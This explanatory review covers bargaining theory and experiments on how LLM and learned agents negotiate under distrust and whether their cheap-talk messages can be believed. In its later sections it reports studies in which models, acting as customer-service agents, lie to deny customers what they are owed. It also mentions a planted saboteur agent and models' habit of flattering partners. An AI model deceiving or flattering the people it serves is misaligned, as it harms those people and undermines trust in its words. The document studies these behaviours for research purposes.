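# How learned AI agents bargain under distrust, and whether their messages can be believed

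## Bargaining and the agents that learn it

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from a deal decide which deal to make. Buyers and sellers bargain over prices, unions and employers over wages, and states over trade. Computer programs now bargain too, over prices, goods and joint plans. Many of them are *learned agents*, programs that learned to bargain from data or rewards instead of following rules written by a programmer.

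*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies honesty among bargaining language models. It uses the example of two learned agents, a seller and a buyer, who negotiate the price of one kilogram of white rice by text message. The seller can always get $1.00 for the rice on the open market, and the buyer can always get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00. Suppose the seller opens at $1.90 and cites current wholesale prices. The buyer offers $1.20 and mentions a cheap shop around the corner. They continue until they agree on a price or one of them gives up.

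The seller's $1.00 and the buyer's $2.00 are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices at which each still prefers a deal to none. Any price in between leaves both better off. Their total gain from the deal, the *surplus*, is $1.00 whichever price they pick, and the price only determines how it is divided. At $1.20, the seller gains 20 cents and the buyer gains 80.

The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail. Here both go back to the open market and gain nothing over what they could have had anyway, so it is zero for each. Reservation prices depend on the disagreement point. If another customer offered the seller $1.40, the seller's reservation price would rise to $1.40 and the surplus with the first buyer would shrink to 60 cents.

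In most real bargaining, the buyer and seller each know their own reservation price but not the other's. A fact that one party knows and the other does not is *private information*. Besides a reservation price, it can be how much a party wants each item when they are dividing goods, or whether a party is honest or in a hurry.

### The Nash solution

If both agents knew both reservation prices, what price should they expect? Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave an answer that still serves as a benchmark. He imagined two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of the other's preferences. Write u₁ and u₂ for what a deal is worth to each of them, and d₁ and d₂ for what they get without one. The Nash solution is the possible deal that maximises

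(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of the two gains. (Nash set both d's to zero, which loses nothing.) For the rice, a price p gives the seller a gain of p − 1 and the buyer a gain of 2 − p. The product (p − 1)(2 − p) is zero at either end of the range, 0.16 at $1.20, and reaches its peak of 0.25 at $1.50. As long as each extra cent is worth the same to both parties, the Nash price is simply the midpoint between the reservation prices.

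Nash derived the product from four conditions that a sensible solution should meet, and showed that only maximizing the product meets them all. The parties do not settle for a deal if another would leave both better off. If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. Rescaling one party's utility does not change it either, because the units of utility are arbitrary.

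The proof first rescales the parties' gains so that the deal with the largest product of gains gives each party 1. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that deal and (1, 1) would have a larger product. All possible deals therefore fit inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) at the middle of its outer edge. Efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1) to be the choice from the square, and removing the extra deals that the square added does not change that choice.

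Under Nash's solution, bargainers gain equally when they can use money, but may gain unequally when they can't. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. The solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The two gains can't be compared within the theory, so it makes no sense to complain that Bill did better.

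Nash's assumption of full mutual knowledge is a strong one. When reservation prices are private, neither party can compute the midpoint, and each has a reason to misstate its own price. Nash also makes a less noticeable assumption, that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the only threat in the model is to walk away.

### Ultimatums and alternating offers

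The Nash solution specifies the outcome of bargaining but not the negotiation that leads to it. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described another way to find a solution, by modeling the negotiation itself as a game with moves and rules and working out how the players would play it.

The simplest such model is the *ultimatum game*. One party proposes a division of a fixed sum, and the other can only accept or reject it. If the responder accepts, they split the sum as proposed; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the game in the laboratory in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*. Güth and Kocher (2013) set out the standard prediction in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer offers the smallest possible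 amount and keeps the rest. With the rice, a seller who gets to make the only offer asks for $1.99, and a buyer in that position offers $1.01.

Suppose the buyer vows beforehand to refuse any price above $1.50. A seller who believes the vow can do no better than ask for $1.50, and the two plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its own plan alone. Güth and Kocher point out that any division can arise this way. But if the seller asks for $1.60 anyway, refusing costs the buyer 40 cents. A buyer who cares only about money would accept, and a seller who sees this can ignore the vow. Game theorists therefore add a requirement, *subgame perfection*, under which a plan must still be worth following at every point where the player might have to act on it. This rules out empty vows and restores the $1.99 price. Güth and Kocher, however, reject the assumption that responders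 care only about money.

In *alternating offers*, the party that rejects an offer makes the next one, and the talks can continue this way for ever. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses this procedure. Delay must make a deal less valuable to the parties, or they would have no reason to agree today rather than next year. Models usually represent this loss with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A dollar that the parties agree on one round later is worth only δ dollars now.

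Suppose both parties have the same δ, and x is the share of the surplus that a proposer keeps. The responder could refuse, become the proposer in the next round and keep x then, which is worth δx today. So the proposer has to offer δx, and has no reason to offer more. That gives 1 − x = δx, or x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 53 cents of the rice surplus, so a seller who goes first sells at $1.53.

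A bargainer's share grows with their patience. For parties who differ in patience, the lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) give the opener's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ belongs to the opener. A seller at 0.9 who opens against a buyer at 0.8 keeps 71 cents. In this equilibrium the parties agree on the first offer, because both can foresee where the haggling would lead. As a common δ approaches 1, so that waiting a round loses almost no value, the opener's advantage disappears and the price approaches $1.50, which is also the price that Nash's conditions give.

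A known deadline spoils this. If everyone knows which round is the last, and no one loses anything by waiting for it, that round is an ultimatum game and whoever makes the offer takes everything.

Researchers who work with learned agents freely change these rules. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, let the responder in their ultimatum game make counter-offers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues have the buyer and seller name prices simultaneously in each round, and close the deal at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. Unlike the textbook procedures, these set-ups also let the agents send messages alongside their offers.

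### Where the agents' habits come from

One way to create a bargaining agent is to have two untrained neural networks play a bargaining game against each other many times. An algorithm adjusts the networks so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, often called *self-play* when the opponents learn together. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained agents this way to divide a pile of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had a private value, between 0 and 10, for one unit of each type. On its turn, it could propose a division, send a string of symbols, or accept the other's last proposal. The researchers drew the number of turns at random, between 4 and 10, to keep last-round ultimatums from dominating the game.

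Each agent maximised its own expected reward, plus a bonus for varied behaviour that keeps it exploring during training. The reward was the value of the items the agent ended up with or, in another version, the sum of what both agents got. Such an agent is not trained on human text, so everything it does comes from that reward and from the partner it trained with. Its symbols start with no meaning and acquire one only if using them increases the reward. Its habits may also suit only that partner, since, as Cao and colleagues note, agents that don't train with varied partners tend to overfit to the opponent they know.

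A large language model needs no practice at bargaining, only written instructions. It is a network that has learned to predict human text, usually with further training on human judgements of which answers are helpful and safe. Bianchi and colleagues tell the seller what an object cost to make (40 units of an invented currency), tell the buyer what it is willing to pay (60), and give each a goal and a format for offers. Sometimes they add a character, such as "cunning and sly". The model writes its reasoning in a private section, which the software removes before it passes the message to the other agent.

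Nobody has optimised any part of this kind of *LLM agent* for bargaining, and its network is unchanged. Its habits presumably come from the written haggling in its training text, from later training to be agreeable, and from the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that training a model to be helpful does not by itself give it the strategic discipline that negotiation takes.

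Their remedy is to take a language model and train it further on the money it makes. The model plays the buyer, over and over, against a seller that does not change, and at the end of each negotiation it receives the reward

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the price they agreed on. For the rice, a price of $1.50 earns 0.5, a price of $1.20 earns 0.8, and a price of $2.00 earns nothing. Talks without a deal also earn nothing. If the buyer proposes a price above its budget, the negotiation stops with a penalty of −1. Some of the products cost the seller more than the buyer can pay, and there any deal would bring a negative reward, which pushes the model towards walking away. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use much the same reward, and they train only the buyer, only the seller, or one model that plays both roles against itself.

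Such an agent starts with the vocabulary and conversational style of the model it was trained from, and the reward then changes how it uses them. Liu and colleagues stress that their reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it from the prices without a human judge. But the formula has no term for whether the buyer told the truth while bargaining.

### What distrust puts in doubt

In the rice example, both reservation prices are now private. The seller writes that it cannot sell the bag for less than $1.40. If the buyer believes this and proposes splitting the apparent surplus of 60 cents equally, the price is $1.70, which is 20 cents more than the seller would have earned by telling the truth. The buyer can also calculate what the seller gains by lying. A buyer with *prior distrust*, a belief before the talks begin that the other side is likely to lie, refuse to yield or break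 its word, will disregard the claim.

Distrusting the seller's claims protects the buyer from a liar, but it can also prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose the seller truthfully writes that its reservation price is $1.80. The buyer, who expects sellers to write this whether or not it is true, refuses to go above $1.60. There is no deal, and 20 cents of surplus is lost. Better rules would not solve this problem completely. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that when both reservation prices are private, no procedure that the parties would join willingly and answer truthfully can, in general, guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place.

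One question is how distrust affects bargaining. A wary agent might threaten more, deceive the other side first, hold out longer, or break off sooner. It might also settle for an equal division of the goods, which doesn't require either side to believe the other's claims.

The other question is whether the honest seller at $1.80 can achieve anything with words. Its message is *cheap talk*, which means that it costs nothing to send, it binds nobody, and the buyer cannot check it at the time. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), most research on communication between trained agents concerned partners with a common goal. Such partners have little reason to lie. Bargainers both want a deal, but each wants the larger share of it. If the agents learned from scratch, it is an open question whether their symbols come to mean anything. A language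 model's words have meaning from the first message, but the other side may have no reason to act on them.

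## What prior distrust is and how experiments create it

How far a buyer should discount a seller's claim depends on how likely the buyer thought a lie was before the seller wrote anything. Prior distrust can therefore be expressed as a number, the probability that a bargainer puts on facing a bad *type*. (A type is game theorists' name for a party's private information.)

Say the rice buyer thinks that one seller in four has a reservation price of $1.80 and the rest have $1.00. Honest sellers state their true figure. Liars write $1.80 whatever their figure is. Now a seller writes $1.80. If q is the probability that the buyer puts on a seller being a liar, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the claim is true as

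0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75q).

The buyer starts out thinking the claim is 25% likely to be true. After reading the message, it should raise that to 77% if q is 0.1, but only to 27% if q is 0.9. The message and the seller are the same in both cases, and in neither has the buyer seen the seller do anything wrong.

### Lying, stubbornness and default

Distrust affects a buyer's behaviour differently depending on whether the buyer fears that the seller will lie, be stubborn, or default by taking the money and never delivering the rice.

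A buyer who fears only lies will tend to hold out for less than the $1.80 that a seller claims to need.

Fear of stubbornness can hasten a deal. A buyer who is sure that the seller will never move from $1.80 should accept at once, since waiting gains nothing and the deal still leaves the buyer 20 cents. Because the other kind of distrust can delay a deal, an experimenter who induces both together might see no effect.

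Default matters even if the seller tells the truth about its costs. Suppose the buyer has to pay in advance and puts probability b on never receiving the rice. The purchase is then worth 2(1 − b) dollars to the buyer. At b = 0.2 the buyer should pay at most $1.60, and once b passes 0.5 it should not even pay the seller's $1.00. Payment on delivery would solve this problem but would do nothing about a lying or stubborn seller.

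LLM agents tend to conflate these when they judge one another. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents negotiated a series of public projects and rated one another's trustworthiness after each one. In one version, the agents chose their own criteria. All six models gave the most weight to consistency (38 to 62%) and the next most to willingness to compromise (17 to 35%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave honesty about a fifth of the weight, and the other models gave it at most 11%.

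Agents could also read the same conduct in opposite ways. One party in each group was a saboteur that secretly wanted the talks to fail. Among agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast, those told to bargain hard gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56 in one condition, while those told to be pragmatic gave it 0.31. The agents' private notes may explain the difference. Hard bargainers often took a steady run of rejections as a sign of reliability, while pragmatic agents took it as unwillingness to cooperate. But the same parties always had the same roles, so the difference could also come from something else about those parties. A low trust score may therefore mean that the agent expects lies, or only that it expects difficult talks.

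### What can look like distrust

A buyer who refuses a reasonable offer may be hostile rather than distrustful. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could show the buyer a verified invoice showing that the rice cost the seller $1.80. A buyer who only doubted the seller's word would then have no reason to refuse $1.85, but one who wants the seller to lose may still refuse.

The distinction matters because an agent's character can greatly change bargaining results. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with a competitive character won 65% of their games at an average price of about 56, while altruistic sellers won 15% at an average of about 44. If a prompt meant to create distrust also makes the agent more combative, the combativeness alone could produce a large effect.

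Risk aversion is another possible explanation, which researchers can test by replacing the partner with a lottery that has the same odds. They have done this with the *trust game*, in which one player, the trustor, receives $10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reports several variations with GPT-4 and other early models, each playing a range of characters. In one variation, 72% of GPT-4's characters took a chance on another person, but only 21% took a gamble that was equally likely to pay off. Among human players, the figures were 54% and 29%. An agent that cared only about the odds would have treated the two choices alike. *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*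 (2022) used a similar check on an OpenAI model. The model consistently took the certain option when no partner was involved, so a taste for uncertainty can't explain why it trusted people.

Another problem with the trust game is that players also send money out of generosity. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average in the ordinary game and still sent $6.30 when the second player could not return anything, so only about 60 cents of its transfer depended on the possibility of a return. The difference was much larger for humans, who sent $6.00 in the ordinary game and $3.60 when nothing could be returned. An agent that sends little may just be less generous, and its transfers don't show whether it would believe a claim about the price of rice.

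Finally, a buyer may become suspicious for good reason during the talks. If the seller calls $1.90 its final offer and then drops to $1.70, any buyer should doubt the next "final" offer. To find out which buyers were distrustful beforehand, the experimenter has to look at their opening moves or their responses to the first claim, before the seller has given them any evidence.

### How experimenters induce distrust

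The easiest way to create distrust is to put it in the prompt. The 2024 trust-game experiments included the instruction "you must not trust the other player", and most of the models then sent less money, with text-davinci-003 sending $1.26 less. But an agent in a trust game can obey such an instruction only by sending less, so the result may show obedience and not a belief about the partner. In bargaining, there are many ways to obey. The agent could doubt the other side's claims, as the experimenter intends, or it could take the instruction as a cue to be hostile and make harsher demands and threats.

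An agent may also fail to act on a belief that the experimenter states in its prompt. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three open models which kinds of people would send more in the trust game, and then had the same models play such people. The correlation between the predicted order and the actual play ranged from none to strong (0.83), depending on the model and how the researchers put the question. When the researchers imposed their own beliefs through the prompt, the match tended to get worse. These beliefs were about the character the model was playing, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a model acts on beliefs about a partner. Still, an experimenter can't assume that an agent told that a seller is a liar will bargain as though that were true.

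Experimenters can also give the agent a history of betrayal, such as a transcript in which the same seller promised delivery and sent nothing. This seems closer to how people come to distrust one another, but the transcript also contains prices, phrases and tactics that the agent may copy. Sarker and colleagues avoid this by carrying over only a reputation score between 0 and 1 for each partner from one negotiation to the next.

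A score is easy to vary, but its meaning depends on the explanation that comes with it. Here the agents read that a high score means the party's words have matched its votes and its proposals "have left room for others", so the score combines honesty with flexibility. Mentioning trust at all may also have an effect. When Sarker and colleagues fixed every score at a neutral 0.5 and told the agents how to use the scores, agreement was 5 to 5.5 percentage points lower than without any mention of trust in three of four comparisons, and 3.5 points higher in the fourth. These differences are within the margins of error, but they are a reason to give the control group a neutral score instead of no score.

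A planted adversary like the saboteur gives the agents a real reason for distrust, but it also changes the negotiation directly. A deal needed four of the five votes, so if the saboteur voted no, all four honest parties had to agree. That would have made deals harder to reach even if nobody had suspected anything.

The experimenter can also just tell the agent who its partner is. In the 2024 experiments most models sent more money to a partner labelled human than to one labelled an LLM agent. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent 40 cents more than usual to humans and 84 cents less to LLM agents. That could be distrust of machines. It could equally be that generosity towards a program seems pointless. (Whether models also lie more to other models is a separate question.)

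### Asking a model how much it trusts

With so many possible confounds, an experimenter will want to check that the treatment changed the agent's trust, and the obvious way is to ask the agent. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers to such questions match their behavior in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and always paired a model with a copy of itself. One copy, the trustee, had to gain the trust of the other, the trustor. In some conversations the trustee made small talk for three turns, with instructions such as to use humour or offer compliments. In others the researchers inserted one of six friendly conversations they had written. They also described a relationship, such as a long collaboration, in the trustor's prompt, both with and without small talk. There were 24 variants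 in all.

After this the researchers measured trust in three ways:

- **A questionnaire.** The trustor answered 18 questions from a psychological scale for couples, which cover dependability, predictability and faith in the partner.
- **Investment games.** It played 36 variations on the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
- **Persuasion.** It answered 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and made 1,225 comparisons between politicians, after the trustee had argued against the answer it would normally give. The argument was word for word the same in every condition, so any difference had to come from the earlier conversation or the prompt.

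The researchers compared each result with the answer that the model gave in a fresh conversation without any trust-building.

On the questionnaire, GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner after building rapport. Gemini reported more faith and found its partner more predictable, while DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. In the investment games, trust-building mostly led Gemini to invest more and made little difference to GPT-4o. At higher stakes, it led DeepSeek to invest less than it would have with a stranger. The effect was clearest in persuasion, where every approach made the models significantly easier to persuade. On the yes-or-no questions, small talk alone raised the rate at which they changed their answers by 16 to 18 points, depending on the style. A prompt that only told the trustor it was talking to another AI raised the rate by about 1 point.

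Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 variants by how much they raised each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put the variants in the same order, and −1 means opposite orders. The two persuasion tasks agreed closely (0.88), and the three parts of the questionnaire agreed moderately (0.34 to 0.64). The agreement disappeared or reversed between different types of measure. Stated faith correlated at 0.13 with persuasion on the yes-or-no questions. It correlated at −0.54 with investment at medium stakes, so the variants that most raised the faith models said they had in their partners tended to raise the money they gave them least.

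The correlations compare variants, averaged over three models that are now old, so they don't show that a model that professes more trust in a given conversation will invest less in it. Ceiling effects may also have contributed, because a model whose baseline answer was already the most trusting one could only go down. The researchers only tried to build trust, so the pattern might differ for distrust. But the results rule out the assumption that a model's stated trust can stand in for its behaviour. The researchers suspect that stated trust largely reflects social cues and the models' habit of flattering whoever they talk to.

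A bargaining experiment should therefore check for distrust by observing how the agents bargain. The experimenter could have the seller state a cost in half of the negotiations and see how much the statement changes the buyer's next offer. This measures *credulity*, the readiness to act on the other side's unverified claims. Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead have a separate language model, which knows both reservation prices, judge how credulous each agent was. Neither method would detect a fear of default, which is more naturally measured by how much the buyer will pay in advance.

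### The closest experiments and the missing one

No experiment found so far varies prior distrust in bargaining between AI agents and then counts threats, ultimatums, lies, rounds and equal splits, though two come close.

The closer one is a check that Sarker and colleagues ran on their own method. They started all the trust scores at 0.1 in one condition and at 0.9 in another, and changed nothing else. Each condition had 200 negotiations, in ten series of 20, between agents running on Grok-4.1-Fast. The agents were given guidance on how to use the scores.

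| Starting trust | Deals reached | Average rounds to a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.5% | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | 53.5% | 11.5 |

Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, nor was the difference in how much the honest parties gained. But low starting trust did make the agents better at spotting the saboteur. They gave it the lowest score of all their partners 14 percentage points more often than agents that started out trusting (95% confidence interval 7 to 21). Every partner started with the same score, so the starting score alone could not have singled out the saboteur. Presumably the distrustful agents judged their partners' conduct more critically.

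The experiment could have missed an effect of distrust on bargaining. After each negotiation, the new score was 70% the old score and 30% the latest assessment. If agents in both conditions had assessed their partners alike, the initial gap of 0.8 between their scores would have shrunk to 0.13 by the sixth of 20 negotiations. The prompt also called the starting score "an uninformed prior", which gave the agents a reason to ignore it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. When about half of negotiations end in a deal, detecting a difference of ten percentage points in the deal rate with 80% probability requires nearly 400 independent negotiations per condition, and detecting a five-point difference requires nearly 1,600.

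In the other experiment, the listener is the distrustful party and the researchers measure how the speaker behaves. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests 18 models as customer-service agents that have a business reason to deny customers something they are owed. A simulated customer starts with low, medium or high trust. The models lied in 24 to 25% of cases at every level of trust. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, distrustful customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting customers caught 32%. This gap arises partly because the researchers designed the distrustful customer to check more claims. The steady rate of lying is more informative, since it suggests that facing a sceptic made these models neither more nor less honest. The result may not carry over to haggling, because the rules already settle whether a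 refund is due, whereas hagglers have to find a price.

The missing experiment could use a setup as simple as the rice sale. The prompt could create distrust without suggesting hostility by stating how many of the last 100 sellers on this market misstated their costs, for example 10 or 90. Other buyers would read a similar base rate for sellers who never moved from their first price, or who failed to deliver. The sellers would be identical in all conditions, so any difference in the buyers' first moves would come from their beliefs.

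Several comparison groups would control for the confounds. One would be given an aggressive character but no information about sellers. A second would read a neutral base rate, so that it was also prompted to consider trust. A third would face a lottery with the same odds as the risk of default. The experiment should use several wordings of each statement and test several models.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, shows that this kind of design is practical. It tests every combination of two buyer types, two proposal orders and four patience settings, and compares the results with a known equilibrium. A similar benchmark would help in experiments on distrust, because holding out longer is sometimes the right response to a probable liar. Without one, an experimenter could see that distrust changed the bargaining but not whether it made the agent bargain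 worse.

Most of the outcomes are easy to count. The seller's cost and the buyer's budget are in their prompts, so a program can check any figure they state against the truth. It can also record the number of rounds and whether the price divides the surplus equally. A human or a model has to read the messages to identify threats and ultimatums, preferably without knowing which condition the messages came from. The sellers should not know the condition either, because a seller that expects not to be believed may stop making claims, and the experimenter could then not separate the effect of the buyer's distrust from the effect of the seller's response to it.

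## When a costless message can be believed

A buyer who knows nothing about a seller's honesty can still ask who would want to send a given message. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) applies this question to a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco has two positions to fill, one suited to high ability and the other to low ability. Sally knows her own ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely.

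Suppose Rayco is choosing a job for Sally, who would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong one. If she says her ability is high, Rayco can believe her, because with low ability she would not want the demanding job. Her message is costless, but she has a reason to tell the truth because she wants Rayco to give her the job that suits her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability either way, and Rayco would learn nothing from the claim.

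Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. A rice seller's message that its reservation price is $1.80 is not self-signalling, because a seller with a reservation price of $1.00 would also want the buyer to believe it.

### Why vague messages survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between these extremes, where the sender wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. In the model, the sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who reads it and takes an action that affects them both.

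Say a grocer is ordering next month's rice from a wholesaler. The wholesaler is the sender, and knows how much the grocer's customers will buy. The grocer knows only that the amount is between 0 and 1,000 kg, with every amount equally likely, and wants to order exactly what will sell. The wholesaler wants the order to be 50 kg larger than that, but no larger, because a grocer stuck with unsold rice makes a bad customer. This 50 kg difference is the sender's *bias*, b, and both parties know it. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the actual order and the order it wants.

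The grocer can't rely on exact figures here. If the grocer ordered whatever amount the wholesaler named, a wholesaler who expected sales of 400 kg would say 450. The grocer could subtract 50 from every figure, but then the wholesaler would say 500. The wholesaler can offset any fixed discount by adding it to the claim.

Suppose instead that the wholesaler can say only "low", "medium" or "high", and that the grocer responds by ordering 67, 300 or 733 kg. If the wholesaler expects sales of 120 kg, it wants an order of 170. "Low" gets it 103 kg too little and "medium" 130 kg too much, so it truthfully says "low". If it expects sales of 140 kg, it wants 190, which is closer to the "medium" order, so it says "medium". The wholesaler switches from "low" to "medium" at 133 kg and from "medium" to "high" at 467 kg (2/15 and 7/15 of the whole range). The grocer's three orders are the midpoints of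 the resulting ranges, and a grocer who knows only which of these ranges expected sales fall in can't do better. The wholesaler would still like to exaggerate by 50 kg, but the three messages are too coarse for that.

At each cut-off, the wholesaler must be indifferent between the orders on either side. Let the range below the cut-off have width w₁ and the range above it width w₂. The lower order is then w₁/2 below the cut-off and the higher one w₂/2 above it, while the order that the wholesaler wants is b above it. The two are equally far from what the wholesaler wants if

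w₁/2 + b = w₂/2 − b, or w₂ = w₁ + 4b.

So each range is 200 kg wider than the one below it, and the widths are 133, 333 and 533 kg. "High" is the vaguest word because the wholesaler is tempted to exaggerate upwards.

A fourth word would not fit, because even if the lowest range had no width, the next three would need 200, 400 and 600 kg, which total more than the 1,000 kg available. In general, N words are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than the whole range, so two words require the bias b to be below a quarter of the range. If the wholesaler wants at least 250 kg more than the grocer does, no message can be informative, and the grocer orders 500 kg whatever the wholesaler says.

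With the smaller bias, vague talk is still worth a lot. The grocer's average squared error is 81% lower with three words than with none. The wholesaler gains just as much, because its average loss is always the grocer's plus b². Crawford and Sobel prove that, under some further assumptions, both parties would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges if they had to choose before the sender learned the fact. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist and corrected them. The theorem itself was right.)

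The model bears only indirectly on distrust, because it assumes that both parties know the bias. It does not cover a grocer who overestimates the wholesaler's greed. Haggling over a price is also harder than the grocer's problem, because a seller wants the highest price the buyer will pay, whatever the seller's own cost. The seller therefore has no reason to limit its exaggeration unless it puts the deal at risk.

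### Babbling and shared language

Even when Sally has every reason to be honest, the game has another equilibrium in which Rayco ignores her. She may then as well make random noises, which Rayco is right to ignore. In this *babbling* equilibrium, messages carry no information and don't affect what anyone does. Farrell and Rabin point out that every game of cheap talk has one. The grocer and the wholesaler could babble too, or they could use two words with a cut-off at 400 kg. The theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium they play.

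A distrustful pair could easily get stuck in babbling. A buyer who expects empty claims ignores them, so the seller has no reason to choose its claims carefully, and the buyer's expectation comes true. Neither can end the babbling by changing only its own behaviour.

Farrell and Rabin think that babbling is absurd in a case like Sally's first one. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low if Rayco knew the code, but English saves them the trouble of agreeing on one. Farrell and Rabin assume that a listener will understand a message even without believing it, which they call the *rich-language assumption*. This is plausible for two LLM agents, but not for two networks that learn to bargain from scratch, whose symbols start with no meaning, so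 their training begins with babbling.

People who share a language may withhold information even when they have no incentive to lie, as an example from Farrell and Rabin shows. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she keeps this to herself, Rayco will hire her as a well-paid manager to choose the task, which is worth 3 to her. If she tells, Rayco will hire her for the right task at a lower salary, which is worth 2. There is an equilibrium in which she tells, but it requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. If Rayco understands that she is refusing, she will refuse. Similarly, a seller that can decline to state its cost may have good reasons to do so, and its silence need not be a sign of deceit.

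### Promises and plans

Bargainers also talk about what they will do. The listener can then also ask whether the speaker would still want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. If so, the message is *self-committing*. In another example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan tells Roberto that she is going to a particular restaurant, and both want to eat together. Her message passes both tests, because she wants him to believe it only if it is true, and if he does believe it, she will want to go there.

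A rice seller's message "pay now and I will ship tomorrow" fails both conditions if nothing happens to sellers who don't ship. The seller wants the buyer to believe the message whether or not it plans to ship, and once it has the money, it would give up rice by shipping and get nothing more in return.

Some messages are self-committing without being self-signalling. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if not. One hunter says, "I will hunt stag." If she thinks the other believes her, she will hunt stag, since 9 beats 8. But even if she plans to hunt rabbits, she would like the other to believe her, because she would then get 8 instead of 7. Farrell and Rabin report that the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from this that the message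 is worthless. They acknowledge the force of his argument but suspect that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag.

Bargainers who both want an agreement face a further difficulty when they prefer different ones. Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they speak at the same time and both name the opera, they will probably go. If each names a favourite, each announcement would be credible on its own, but together they don't settle where the couple will go. Farrell and Rabin cite a result that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least as much as from giving in to the other's favourite plan, but they stress that no amount of talk reliably produces an efficient outcome.

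### Talk before a deal

In the simplest kind of sale, talk doesn't help either side earn more. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, study a buyer and a seller who each have private information and can exchange any number of messages before the seller posts a take-it-or-leave-it price. They prove that when one item is sold once and each party has private information only about its own cost or value, every equilibrium has a counterpart with uninformative messages in which every type of buyer and seller earns just as much.

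One of their examples shows what goes wrong. The item is worth $100 to 5% of buyers, $50 to 30% and $10 to the other 65%. It costs the seller $40 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Without talk, the seller's best price is $50 at either cost, so most buyers go without. The buyer could propose a code in which buyers who value the item at $100 or $10 say "A" and those who value it at $50 say "B". After "A", the seller would charge $100 if its cost is $40 and $10 if its cost is zero. After "B", it would charge $50. If everyone kept to the code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the item at $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and can expect to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller foresees this and ignores the message.

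Talk becomes useful when the parties have something besides price to discuss. In another of their examples, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, that cost the dealer $30. Half of the buyers are sticklers, who will pay $40 for a car in their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who will pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. Each kind of buyer is equally likely to prefer red or blue.

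If the dealer has a red car and hears nothing, its best price is $46, and no stickler buys. If a buyer first says "I prefer red", the dealer knows that even a stickler would pay $40, and it does better by dropping the price to $40, which guarantees a sale. If the buyer says "I prefer blue", the dealer stays at $46. Buyers have no reason to lie, since they don't yet know which colour the dealer has. On average, the dealer's profit rises from $8 to $9 and the buyer's gain from 50 cents to $2.

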